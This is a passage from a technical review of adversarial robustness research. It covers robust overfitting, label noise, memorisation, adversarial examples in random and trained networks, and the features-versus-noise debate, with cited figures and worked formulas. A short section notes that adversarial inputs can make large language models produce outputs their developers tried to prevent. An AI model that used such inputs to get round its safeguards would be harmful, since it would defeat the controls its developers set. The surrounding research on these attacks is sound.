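Hassani and Javanmard's result doesn't contradict Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness. The law gives the number of parameters a smooth exact fit needs, but Hassani and Javanmard point out that a robust model may not need to fit the training data exactly. Width also has little chance to help in their setting because the true function is linear, so a network with many more units than input dimensions can use the extra units for little except fitting noise. Wider networks could do better if the true function needed many hidden units.

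### Features that differ, and other penalties

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) derives exact formulas for linear classifiers whose features differ in variance, in relevance to the label and in how far an adversary can move them. It proves that with only one type of feature, the effect of adversarial training on both standard and adversarial error becomes negligible as data become abundant, shrinking at least as fast as d/n, the ratio of features to training examples, whatever the training radius.

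A short calculation explains this. With unlimited data, uniform Euclidean adversarial training gives a coefficient along each principal direction proportional to

sᵢθᵢ*/(sᵢ + c),

where sᵢ is the variance and the constant c grows from zero as the training radius increases. If all variances are equal, this only rescales θ*, which leaves the classifier unchanged.

Tanner and colleagues say that their proposition also covers the setting of Javanmard and colleagues' 2020 paper. It covers that paper's inputs but not its loss, because the paper uses squared error, for which rescaling matters. In the first row of the regression table, adversarial training with unlimited data clearly helps, lowering the adversarial risk from 2.05 to 1.76.

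With two types of feature, adversarial training has a lasting effect on classifiers too. Tanner and colleagues consider a group of features with high variance and a group with low variance. An attack of the same size disrupts the low-variance group more. Under certain conditions on the two groups, giving the low-variance group more protection during training raises the standard error but leaves fewer correctly classified inputs within the adversary's reach. The total error under attack falls if the attack is weak enough. So the finding that standard and robust accuracy rise and fall together under Euclidean attacks holds when the variances are equal but does not hold in general.

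The direction of the attack also affects whether protection reduces accuracy. If the adversary mainly moves inputs perpendicular to the true coefficients, a large enough training radius can remove the attack's effect without reducing accuracy. If the attack is aligned with the coefficients, a single training radius works best, and one has to find it by cross-validation.

Tanner and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training is just a form of ridge regularisation. They tuned the ridge penalty to minimise standard error at each training radius, and the error still depended on the radius. For small radii, they approximate adversarial training by a penalty with two terms, one proportional to the length of the coefficient vector and the other to the square of that length, whereas ridge has only the squared term.

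The type of penalty also matters. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) gives exact formulas for classifiers trained with many combinations of attack norm and penalty norm, for Gaussian features of equal variance. The error under attack depends on three properties of the trained coefficients: their overlap with the true ones, their Euclidean length, and their size in the dual norm of the attack. Penalising the dual norm can substantially improve both accuracy and robustness. For attacks that change every feature, the dual norm is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

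Vilucchio and colleagues find that when data are scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as the attack gets stronger. Hassani and Javanmard trained their networks without any penalty, and those networks did worse than predicting zero in this same regime. Their curves therefore show the effect of adding width alone, and a well-chosen penalty might remove part of the harm.

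## Why does robust test error rise late in adversarial training?

The exact formulas describe models trained to the end, but deep networks are often more robust if adversarial training stops earlier. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that a network's error on perturbed test images reaches a minimum partway through adversarial training and then rises, while its error on perturbed training images keeps falling. They named this robust overfitting.

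### Best and final error in image classifiers

Rice and colleagues used four image datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their main attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a small random change to the image. On the three smaller datasets, it then takes ten steps of 2/255 per pixel in the direction that raises the loss, and after each step it caps the total change to each pixel at 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this cap is about 3 per cent of the range. The table gives test errors in per cent at the epoch with the lowest robust error and at the end of training.

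| Dataset | Attack radius per pixel | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Error without attack, at best epoch | Error without attack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

On the three smaller datasets, the late epochs slightly improve accuracy on ordinary images but make the network easier to attack, so ordinary test error alone gives no reason to stop training. The ImageNet result is less clear, because both errors rise and the final robust error fluctuates by about 9 points. On the three smaller datasets, robust error rises less under Euclidean attacks, for example by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10.

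Choosing the best epoch by its test error makes robust error look slightly lower than it should. When 1,000 held-out training images were used to decide when to stop, a ResNet-18 network had 46.9 per cent robust test error on CIFAR-10, against 46.7 at its best epoch. Early stopping accounted for much of the progress that newer methods had reported. TRADES, then a leading method, had a published robust error of 43.4 per cent, which rose to 50.6 when Rice and colleagues trained it to convergence. Under their slightly stronger attack, their reproduction of TRADES had an error of 45.0 per cent at its best epoch, and plain PGD training with early stopping had 43.2.

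No other remedy did better by itself. At the end of training, robust error was 48.8 per cent with cutout, which masks a square of each image, and 49.1 per cent with mixup, which trains on blends of two images. It was 53.0 per cent with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights and 55.2 per cent with a penalty on their squares, though an appendix gives 51.4 per cent for the squared penalty. Stronger penalties stopped the late rise in robust error only by making the network worse throughout training.

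Extra data helped more. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images, using labels predicted by an ordinary classifier, and the best robust error fell to 40.2 per cent. But the error varied by almost 10 percentage points from epoch to epoch, so they still had to choose a good epoch.

On CIFAR-10, robust test error began to rise shortly after a tenfold cut in the learning rate at epoch 100. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother error curves, but with the same rise and a higher minimum error. On SVHN, the rise began before any cut in the learning rate.

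### Wider networks and much longer training

Making the model larger did not eliminate the late rise, though double descent might suggest that it would. Rice and colleagues widened their CIFAR-10 network step by step and found double descent in robust test error, with the peak well before the network was wide enough to fit the perturbed training images. Going from 10 to 20 times the basic width lowered the best error from 43.2 to 41.8 per cent and the final error from 51.4 to 48.8 per cent, so the late rise shrank only from 8.2 to 7.0 points. They concluded that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena.

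However, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, trained for much longer at a constant learning rate and found that a fairly large network's robust test error falls again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network's error rose without falling again, and a small network's error fell steadily. The late rise may therefore be the middle of a double descent in training time, with the second fall coming after the 200 epochs that Rice and colleagues ran.

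### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since made networks considerably more robust, but the late rise remains. In 2026, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* still describes robust overfitting as a central failure mode. It lists early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. Weight averaging replaces the final weights with an average of the weights over many training steps. The paper also reports that large, carefully designed networks are much more robust than compact ones trained the same way.

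*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reviews work on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy rises with network size and the amount of synthetic training data, then levels off near 90 per cent, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people. Better synthetic images make training more efficient. Larger networks are generally more robust on ImageNet too, but larger language models are not consistently more robust. These findings concern how robust a network can become, and a network that reaches a higher peak can still lose robust accuracy later in training.

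How much robust test error rises late in training depends on the attack. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 networks trained at perturbation radii from 2/255 to 8/255 and finds much less overfitting at 2/255. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, attributes robust overfitting to the training objective. In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker maximises the same loss that the network minimises. The thesis instead has the attacker maximise the amount by which a wrong class outscores the right one. It reports that this change eliminates robust overfitting, but elsewhere says only that the change mitigates it.

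### Can more data make an adversarially trained model worse?

Extra images helped in Rice and colleagues' experiments, but Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) argue in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* that more data can increase an adversarially trained model's loss on unperturbed test inputs. Their result therefore concerns how adversarial training can harm ordinary prediction rather than robustness.

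Their main model has two Gaussian clusters centred at μ and −μ, an attack that changes every feature by up to ε, and the loss −yxᵀθ, with each coefficient of θ kept between −W and W. Their Theorem 1 has three cases. When ε is well below the entries of μ, more data always lowers the loss. When ε is just below them, the loss falls, rises and falls again as the number of training samples n grows. When ε is larger than all of them, the loss eventually rises with every additional sample.

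The middle case rests on an error. Let u be the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training set. The adversarial training loss is then −uᵀθ + ε‖θ‖₁, so one can choose each coefficient separately. Min and colleagues set coefficient j to W times the sign of uⱼ − ε·sign(uⱼ), a formula they take from an earlier paper. When |uⱼ| is below ε, this formula gives the coefficient the opposite sign to uⱼ, which adds W(|uⱼ| + ε) to the loss, the largest amount possible. A coefficient of zero would add nothing. The correct solution is W·sign(uⱼ) when |uⱼ| exceeds ε, and zero otherwise.

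For a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ in each cluster, the expected loss on unperturbed inputs is then

−Wμ[Φ((μ − ε)√n/σ) + Φ((μ + ε)√n/σ) − 1],

where Φ is again the standard Gaussian distribution function. If ε is below μ, both Φ terms grow with n, so more data always helps and the double descent disappears. The table uses μ = 1 and σ = 2, as in Min and colleagues' illustration, with W = 1. The best possible loss is −1, and a model that always predicts zero has a loss of 0.

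| Samples n | ε = 0.9, printed formula | ε = 0.9, corrected | ε = 1.5, printed formula | ε = 1.5, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.36 | −0.44 | −0.13 | −0.32 |
| 20 | −0.20 | −0.59 | 0.71 | −0.13 |
| 100 | −0.38 | −0.69 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | −0.89 | −0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

After the correction, a strong adversary still causes harm, but less of it. At ε = 1.5 the adversary can reverse the feature's average. With two samples, u often exceeds ε by chance, so the model still uses the feature, which helps on unperturbed inputs. Training on more samples reliably discards the feature.

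Min and colleagues' second model does not depend on the faulty formula. It has N columns, each with a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ, and the classifier can set a different threshold in each column. If the attack radius exceeds 2μ, protecting one training point moves the threshold past the other point in its column, so the classifier gets that point wrong. After n training samples, the expected test error is ½(1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ). With 100 columns, it is about 5 per cent after 10 samples, 32 per cent after 100 and 50 per cent after 1,000.

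A rise followed by a fall may still occur under other losses. Min and colleagues saw this pattern in simulations of a one-dimensional classifier with 0-1 loss, at radii between 0.7 and 1 times the distance from a cluster centre to the midpoint. But extra data does harm when the attack is about as large as the separation between the classes, and an attack of 8/255 on photographs is usually far smaller.

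### Clean features and memorised training points

Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, try to explain why adversarially trained networks can fit perturbed training images and classify new images well, yet fail when those new images are attacked. They first show that this does not require a very large network. Suppose the two classes are more than 2ε apart and a network of moderate size classifies unperturbed inputs well but is easy to attack. Adding a correction that returns the right label throughout a ball of radius ε around each training input makes the network fit every perturbed training input, but leaves it as vulnerable as before almost everywhere else.

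With n training inputs in d dimensions, the correction takes about nd extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 150 million. Under Bubeck and Sellke's law, interpolating noisy labels smoothly takes the same order of parameters, and the construction is similar, with one local correction for each training point. A truly robust classifier can need a number of parameters exponential in d, but Li and Li prove this only for a specially constructed distribution.

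Their other main theorem follows gradient descent. Each input consists of several patches. One contains the signal αyw, where y is the label, w is a vector of length 1 and α is the signal's strength. The others contain Gaussian noise perpendicular to w. The adversary can move the signal patch along w by slightly less than α, which almost erases the signal. The network is a two-layer convolutional network, and its loss combines unperturbed and perturbed examples. Training has three stages:

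1. The network learns the signal well enough to classify unperturbed inputs.
2. Learning of the signal almost stops. The unperturbed examples now have little loss, and the perturbed ones contain too little signal to affect the weights much.
3. The network memorises the noise patches of each training example, which lets it classify the perturbed training inputs.

A new input has different noise, so memorisation doesn't help the model classify it. Test error is close to zero without an attack and at least about one half under attack.

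The failure comes from how the network learns, since a simple robust solution exists. A single hidden unit aligned with w ignores the noise and classifies every perturbed input correctly, because the perturbation never removes all of the signal. The theorem proves a gap between robust training and test error only at the end of training, and doesn't show that robust test error was lower earlier in training.

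At the end of Li and Li's simulation, accuracy was 98.5 per cent on unperturbed test inputs, 17.5 per cent on perturbed test inputs, and 100 per cent on perturbed training inputs. But they set the attack radius equal to α, which let the adversary erase the signal, so no classifier could have exceeded 50 per cent test accuracy under attack. The simulation therefore doesn't meet the theorem's assumption that a robust classifier exists.

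### Noisy labels, hard images or a complex fit

Researchers have not settled on an explanation. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists explanations based on data requirements, expressive power, training stability and training dynamics. Three ideas have direct experimental support.

Dong and colleagues attribute the rise to noisy labels. In adversarial training, a perturbed image keeps its original label, although the perturbation may have made the image more ambiguous. If such images belong to their original class with probability 0.9, giving every one of them that label is like mislabelling 10 per cent of them. To test this explanation, they perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on these fixed images with standard training. At a perturbation radius of 16/255, the new network overfitted markedly. Networks trained on the original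 images, or on images with much larger Gaussian noise, did not overfit. Gaussian noise doesn't push an image towards another class.

They then replaced the labels with a blend of the original label and the softened predictions of an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the drop in robust accuracy late in training from 5.93 to 0.25 percentage points and raised the final robust accuracy from 41.4 to 48.8 per cent.

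Robust test error can rise late in training even without mislabelled original images. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the rise on CIFAR-10 with no label noise added. This result is consistent with the account of Dong and colleagues, who locate the noise in the perturbed images. The linear classifier of Donhauser and colleagues is a better counterexample, because it overfits even when the training perturbations provably leave every label correct. Dong and colleagues' lower bound on the noise also becomes uninformative when the label of every original image is certain, because the bound's positive term is proportional to the average uncertainty of the labels.

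Another explanation is that adversarial training forces networks to memorise hard or atypical images. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes ResNet-18 networks trained on the easiest, random or hardest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Late in training, robust test accuracy fell most with the hardest images, less with random ones, and not at all with the easiest. Ordinary training on the same subsets caused no severe overfitting, so hard images cause it mainly when the network must also resist attacks. *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* (2023) also links robust overfitting to excessive memorisation of particular training patterns.

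The relabelling experiment kept every hard image and still removed most of the decline, which counts against blaming the images alone. The harm seems to come from fitting hard images with full confidence. Dong and colleagues also found less overfitting on "high-quality" data, but they selected images that an ensemble of networks classified confidently. Those are also the easy images, so the result supports both explanations.

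In Li and Li's experiments on network size, resisting attacks on the training set took more capacity than classifying it, which fits their complexity argument. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, their three smallest networks became accurate under ordinary training, but under adversarial training they learned only to predict the same digit every time. On CIFAR-10, widening a network to 10 times its basic width raised its accuracy on perturbed training images from 64 to 99.6 per cent.

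But a lack of capacity cannot explain the late rise. Rice and colleagues' network was less robust at epoch 200 than at its best epoch, even though it had the same number of parameters and could still represent the more robust function. The small network in Dong and colleagues' experiment showed no rise. Capacity seems to matter because it lets a network memorise perturbed images after it has learned what generalises.

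### What linear models reproduce

Linear models show the same rise. Donhauser and colleagues showed that fitting the training data completely can increase adversarial risk even without label noise, and that early stopping helps. In their regression formula, the advantage of stopping short of an exact fit disappears as the attack radius goes to zero, which agrees with the milder overfitting at 2/255.

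The two errors also move in opposite directions in ridge regression. In the earlier noiseless example, lowering the penalty from its best value to zero slightly reduces the standard risk but raises the adversarial risk. However, that model was not adversarially trained. In Donhauser and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier, both risks rose, unlike the errors on CIFAR-10.

Li and Li remark that linear models can generalise robustly under adversarial training and so fail to explain the pattern in deep networks. This is too sweeping, given Donhauser and colleagues' results, but Li and Li's own mechanism does need a nonlinear model, because a linear model cannot correct its predictions around one training input without changing them elsewhere. The linear results above also do not account for the sudden change after a cut in the learning rate or the second fall after 1,000 epochs.

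The effect of width also differs. Hassani and Javanmard's random-features model, trained without a penalty, eventually loses the signal as it widens, because memorising the labels becomes so easy. Rice and colleagues' networks kept improving up to the largest width the team could train. Those networks learn their features and start with a small weight penalty, and either difference could explain why width helps them.

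## How much do these results explain adversarial examples in deep networks?

Fitting label noise makes some accurate linear and kernel models fragile, and several theorists suggest it does the same to deep networks. Hao and Zhang argue that their theorem helps explain why small perturbations fool accurate networks but not people. Peng and Yang suggest that interpolation may be a key factor. The best direct evidence comes from Sanyal and colleagues, who found that adversarial error rose sharply as networks fitted more random labels.

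But networks trained on the original labels, few of which are wrong, are fragile too. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) report that a standard ResNet-50 classified 94.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 3.7 per cent when an attack changed each pixel by up to 3/255. Sanyal and colleagues' experiments show that adding label noise makes networks more fragile, but not how much of the fragility under the original labels comes from noise.

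### What to expect if noise is the cause

The earlier linear example, with 100 samples, one strong direction and 10,000 weak ones, leads to some testable predictions. Its exact fit has an adversarial risk of 1.25 at radius 0.1.

- Clean labels should remove nearly all of the fragility. In the example, they reduce the adversarial risk to about 0.012.
- Training on each example only once should remove most of it. Suppose each update adds 0.05(y − xᵀθ)x to the coefficients. After one pass, the weak directions retain only about a twentieth of each label's noise, and the adversarial risk is about 0.07.
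- An attack should not transfer to a model trained on other data. Two interpolators fitted to separate samples store their noise in nearly perpendicular directions, so an attack that shifts the first model's prediction by 1 typically shifts the second's by 0.02 or less.
- Attacked inputs should be useless as training data. If one labels each perturbed input with the answer the attack was aiming for, a new model learns the first model's stored noise, which is unrelated to the labels of fresh inputs.

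### Fragility before training

A network can have adversarial examples before it is trained. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves this for networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input x in d dimensions, following the network's gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, almost certainly flips the sign of the output.

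A small perturbation can flip the sign of a random linear function wᵀx when the input x has many dimensions. If w has length 1 and x has d values and length √d, the two are nearly perpendicular and wᵀx is typically about 1 in absolute value. Moving x a distance of about 1 along w, in the direction that pushes the output towards zero, is then enough to flip the sign. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that distance is 1.8 per cent of the input's length.

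Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that wide random networks behave much the same way. The output and the gradient are both of order 1 at an input of length √d. With a smooth activation, the curvature is only of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, so the gradient hardly changes over a distance of order 1 and a single gradient step flips the sign of the output. The proof holds for any width less than exponential in d, but for ReLU networks it also requires somewhat more hidden units than input dimensions.

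Later proofs cover more architectures. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) treats two-layer networks with a wider range of activations. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to deep ReLU networks of fixed depth. It also shows that the result fails for some networks whose depth grows polynomially with d, because a random network that deep can be almost constant, leaving no nearby inputs with the opposite sign. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that one gradient step also suffices for random convolutional networks with smooth activations, with probability at least 0.95. The distance is again of order ‖x‖/√d for typical inputs, which is essentially the smallest possible, since even a random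 linear function requires that much.

These networks have not been trained on any labels, so neither noise nor interpolation can explain why they are easy to attack. But an untrained network's output is arbitrary, so flipping its sign does not turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training, and unless that is shown, the proofs do not apply to trained networks.

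The size of the perturbation is at least similar in trained networks. Crawford and colleagues found that an image has to move an average Euclidean distance of 0.38 before a standard CIFAR-10 network responds to a change in features that similar networks also use. A typical CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 30 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the distance is about 1.3 per cent of that length, close to the 1.8 per cent above. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even from odd MNIST digits, and could usually change the answer with a perturbation a few times as long as ‖x‖/√d. The agreement is suggestive, but other mechanisms could produce fragility of the same size.

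### A robust solution that training misses

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies trained networks directly. In its setting, every label is correct and a robust network exists, but training still leads to a fragile one.

The inputs form k Gaussian clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster centre μⱼ has length √d, and the scatter around it has a standard deviation of at most 1 in every direction. All inputs in a cluster share one label yⱼ. The centres must be nearly perpendicular, and there can't be too many of them. A two-layer ReLU network of any width learns from at least k(ln d)² examples by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimal steps.

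Frei and colleagues rely on the known result that once this training makes the logistic loss small enough, the direction of the weights converges to a stationary point of a maximum-margin problem. The problem is to find the smallest weights for which yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 at every training input, and a stationary point need not be the best solution. They prove that, with high probability, every stationary point gives a network that classifies new inputs accurately.

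They also prove that, if each label belongs to at least a fixed fraction of the clusters, a perturbation of length about √(d/k) flips nearly all of these predictions. The perturbation points along Σ yⱼμⱼ or in the opposite direction, depending on the label. Because this vector depends only on the data distribution, the same perturbation, up to sign, works on almost every input and on every network that training could reach.

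A robust alternative needs only one hidden unit per cluster:

f(x) = Σ yⱼ·max(0, 4μⱼᵀx/d − 2).

Near a cluster centre, only that cluster's unit is active, so small movements towards the other clusters have no effect. Frei and colleagues show that an adversary must move a typical input by more than √d/8 to change this network's prediction.

For example, with 25 perpendicular centres in 10,000 dimensions and very little scatter, the robust network's boundary is about 71 from each centre, halfway to the nearest centre with the opposite label. A linear classifier with coefficients Σ yⱼμⱼ/d also classifies every cluster correctly, but its boundary is only 20 away because an adversary can combine small moves along all 25 centres. Frei and colleagues show that the trained ReLU networks are sensitive to all the clusters in the same way as this linear classifier.

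Interpolation alone can't be the cause here. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, also fits every label, and when the data have little scatter it is about as robust as any classifier can be. Robustness depends on which exact fit training selects. Stopping training early would probably not help much, since a linear model's first gradient step already points roughly along Σ yⱼμⱼ.

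The theorem does not explain why real attacks are so small. Ignoring constants, the perturbation is about 1/√k of the input's length. When the scatter has a standard deviation of 1, the assumptions keep k below about √d, so the perturbation would be at least 13 per cent of the input's length for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The constants in the assumptions are stricter still, so with that much scatter even two clusters require about 1.4 million dimensions. Frei and colleagues showed that training can produce a fragile network even without noise, but their model is very different from ordinary image classification.

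### Attacks computed from a kernel

The earlier kernel results are relevant to networks only if kernels and networks fail under the same attacks. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, tested this on wide two-layer networks. They computed perturbations from the tangent kernel and the training data, without using the trained weights. On networks trained with a small learning rate to distinguish cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, these perturbations did about as much damage as attacks on the networks themselves. By the end of training, they reduced accuracy to zero.

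Tsilivis and Kempe then split the kernel's prediction into parts. Let κᵢ and vᵢ be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, and let k(x) be the vector of similarities between x and the training inputs. The minimum-norm fit is the sum of the functions

fᵢ(x) = k(x)ᵀvᵢ · (vᵢᵀy)/κᵢ.

Dividing by a small κᵢ gives a large weight to the part of the labels that lies along a weak eigenvector. Linear regression stored noise in its weak directions in the same way.

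Each function was tested alone as a classifier on held-out images, with and without a one-step attack. The functions with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many of the others were accurate without an attack but failed under one. A function that contained only fitted noise would not predict held-out labels, so some of the fragility comes from functions that carry real signal.

Tsilivis and Kempe could not obtain a useful, robust classifier by discarding the fragile functions and keeping only the robust ones. Dropping the weak directions does work in the linear example, because they contain only noise.

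If early stopping makes a network more robust, that alone doesn't show that label noise made it vulnerable. Training fits the components with the largest eigenvalues first, so an early-stopped network relies more on robust features even if no label is wrong.

A theory that approximates a network with a fixed kernel, such as Hao and Zhang's network theorem, leaves out changes to the kernel during training. Tsilivis and Kempe found that adversarial training of an ordinary convolutional network changes its kernel substantially, and concentrates more of it in the 20 largest eigenvalues than standard training does.

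### Fragile features that predict

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to patterns in the data that are highly predictive but easy to disturb and meaningless to people. On this view, a network is fragile because it has learned these real patterns.

One of their experiments tests the last of the four expectations above. They perturbed each training image until a network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labeled the image with that class. To a person, nearly all the new labels look wrong. They then trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on ordinary images.

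When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with randomly chosen target classes, the new network was 62.0 per cent accurate, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, they always chose the next class in the list, so the visible content of each image pointed consistently to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 33.4 per cent. The perturbations must therefore contain information about the true classes, which stored noise would not.

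Transfer between networks supports the same conclusion. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that the same perturbation can fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data. Features common to the whole distribution easily explain this, as does Frei and colleagues' theorem, but noise from separate samples does not. The proofs for random networks don't explain it either, because two independent random networks have nearly perpendicular gradients.

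But not every adversarial example works this way. Crawford and colleagues used a method from Nakkiran to construct perturbations that fool one network but not others of the same design. New networks trained on these images did no better than guessing, with 11.3 per cent accuracy when the target classes were random and 7.8 per cent when each target was the next class in the list.

To see how common such model-specific examples are in ordinary attacks, they trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. They measured how much each perturbation changed the four networks' average output, relative to the usual difference between images of the two classes. In the table, an example is model-specific if this ratio is below 0.1. The table also includes a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that seeks weights whose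 loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

| Largest change per pixel | Standard network: accuracy under attack | Standard network: model-specific share of successful attacks | SAM: accuracy under attack | SAM: model-specific share of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
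| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Model-specific examples are in the majority only for the weakest attack. At 8/255, the usual radius for this dataset, they have almost disappeared.

Crawford and colleagues conclude that the remaining attacks manipulate predictive features, but their measure can't distinguish those features from noise that all five networks fitted, because the networks trained on the same images and labels, including the same labeling mistakes. In linear regression, for example, training from zero leads to the same minimum-norm interpolator whatever the order of the data, so an attack on its fitted noise would transfer perfectly between training runs.

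The account based on features also has problems. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are truly useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. It is also hard to train a network on robust features only. Crawford and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 from the features of an adversarially trained network. A new network given standard training on these images had 42.2 per cent accuracy under attack at 3/255 but only 2.0 per cent at 8/255, compared with 61.6 per cent for the adversarially trained network at 8/255. They found that the new network had learned fragile features again. One possible reason, suggested in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), is that robust and fragile features are often entangled.

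### What cleaning, early stopping and regularisation remove

Several experiments limit how much of deep networks' fragility label noise can explain, though there is no single figure for its share. Sanyal and colleagues found that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. In Paleka and Sanyal's comparison on CIFAR-10, fitting human label errors barely reduced robustness. Label noise therefore accounts for the rise in adversarial error when researchers add random labels, but not for most of the error already present.

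Early stopping removes more, at least in adversarially trained networks. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the attack added 38.0 percentage points to the test error at the end of training and 29.3 points at the best epoch, so stopping at that epoch removed about 23 per cent of the added error. Noise may account for some of that 23 per cent, since Dong and colleagues nearly eliminated the decline after the best epoch by softening the labels. The other 77 per cent was already present at the best epoch.

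Regularisation with SAM helps mainly against very weak attacks. At an attack size of 1/255, it reduced the error under attack from 33.5 to 20.9 per cent, mostly by removing model-specific adversarial examples. At 3/255 the error fell only from 96.3 to 92.5 per cent, and at 5/255 it did not improve. SAM left the average distance needed to manipulate predictive features unchanged at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

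These percentages come from different networks, attacks and training methods, so we can't add them up. A direct estimate would require varying the label noise, stopping time and regularisation for one network under one attack. Still, the existing figures make it unlikely that fitted label noise is the main cause of fragility in standard image classifiers.

### Models that see their data about once

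The vulnerability of large language models is hard to reconcile with the view that a model must interpolate its training data to be fragile. Developers usually train these models for roughly one pass over most of their text, and the models don't reproduce every continuation they have seen. Yet adversarial inputs can make them produce outputs that their developers tried to prevent, and Peng and Yang list them among the systems vulnerable to attack.

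The evidence is less clear-cut than it looks. Large text collections contain repeated passages, which a model may memorise, and developers often make several passes over the smaller datasets used in later training. Attacks on language models also tend to add or replace pieces of text, so they have no natural counterpart to a small attack radius. Even a single pass can store noise. In the linear example, the squared length of the stored noise grows with the square of the step size, so training with large steps can retain much of the noise from examples seen only once.

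In theory, a linear model can be easy to attack even without overfitting. With unlimited fresh data, it can learn the true function without fitting any noise. But Dohmatob and Scetbon showed that small attacks can make even the true function predict badly when its coefficients decay slowly.

### The best reply for the noise explanation

Defenders of the noise explanation can argue that the failure of label cleaning would not refute it, because wrong labels are only part of the noise. If a network's main features capture a simplified version of the true function, the rest of the function acts like noise because the network has to fit it at each training image by other means. Ambiguous and unusual images have the same effect even if their labels are correct. Removing wrong labels would leave most of this noise in place.

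They can also point out that Sanyal and colleagues changed the labels directly and observed the effect on robustness, whereas the proofs for random networks describe untrained networks. A network can also both rely on predictive but fragile features and memorize noise, so evidence of such features doesn't rule out memorized noise.

This reply reconciles the explanation with the results on label cleaning, but not with those on transfer. Networks trained on separate samples would fit the unlearned part of the true function at different images, so it would affect each network differently. An attack that exploits these effects in one network should fail on the other, and images perturbed in this way should not help a new network classify fresh ones. The broader definition of noise therefore still conflicts with Szegedy and colleagues' observation and with the 62.0 per cent accuracy in Crawford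 and colleagues' experiment, unless predictive features account for much of the vulnerability.

A modified version of Crawford and colleagues' measurement could estimate how much fitted noise contributes to adversarial examples in deep networks. Researchers would attack a network and test each perturbation on two groups of similar networks, one trained on the same images and the other on separate images from the same source. Attacks that transfer only to the first group would be the most likely to come from fitted noise. Attacks that transfer to both would suggest that the cause is either features of the data or a shared training bias like the one Frei and colleagues describe. To distinguish between these two causes, researchers could look for an equally accurate but more robust network that also fits all the training labels. Frei and colleagues can construct such a network for their clustered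 data, but nobody knows how to construct one for photographs.
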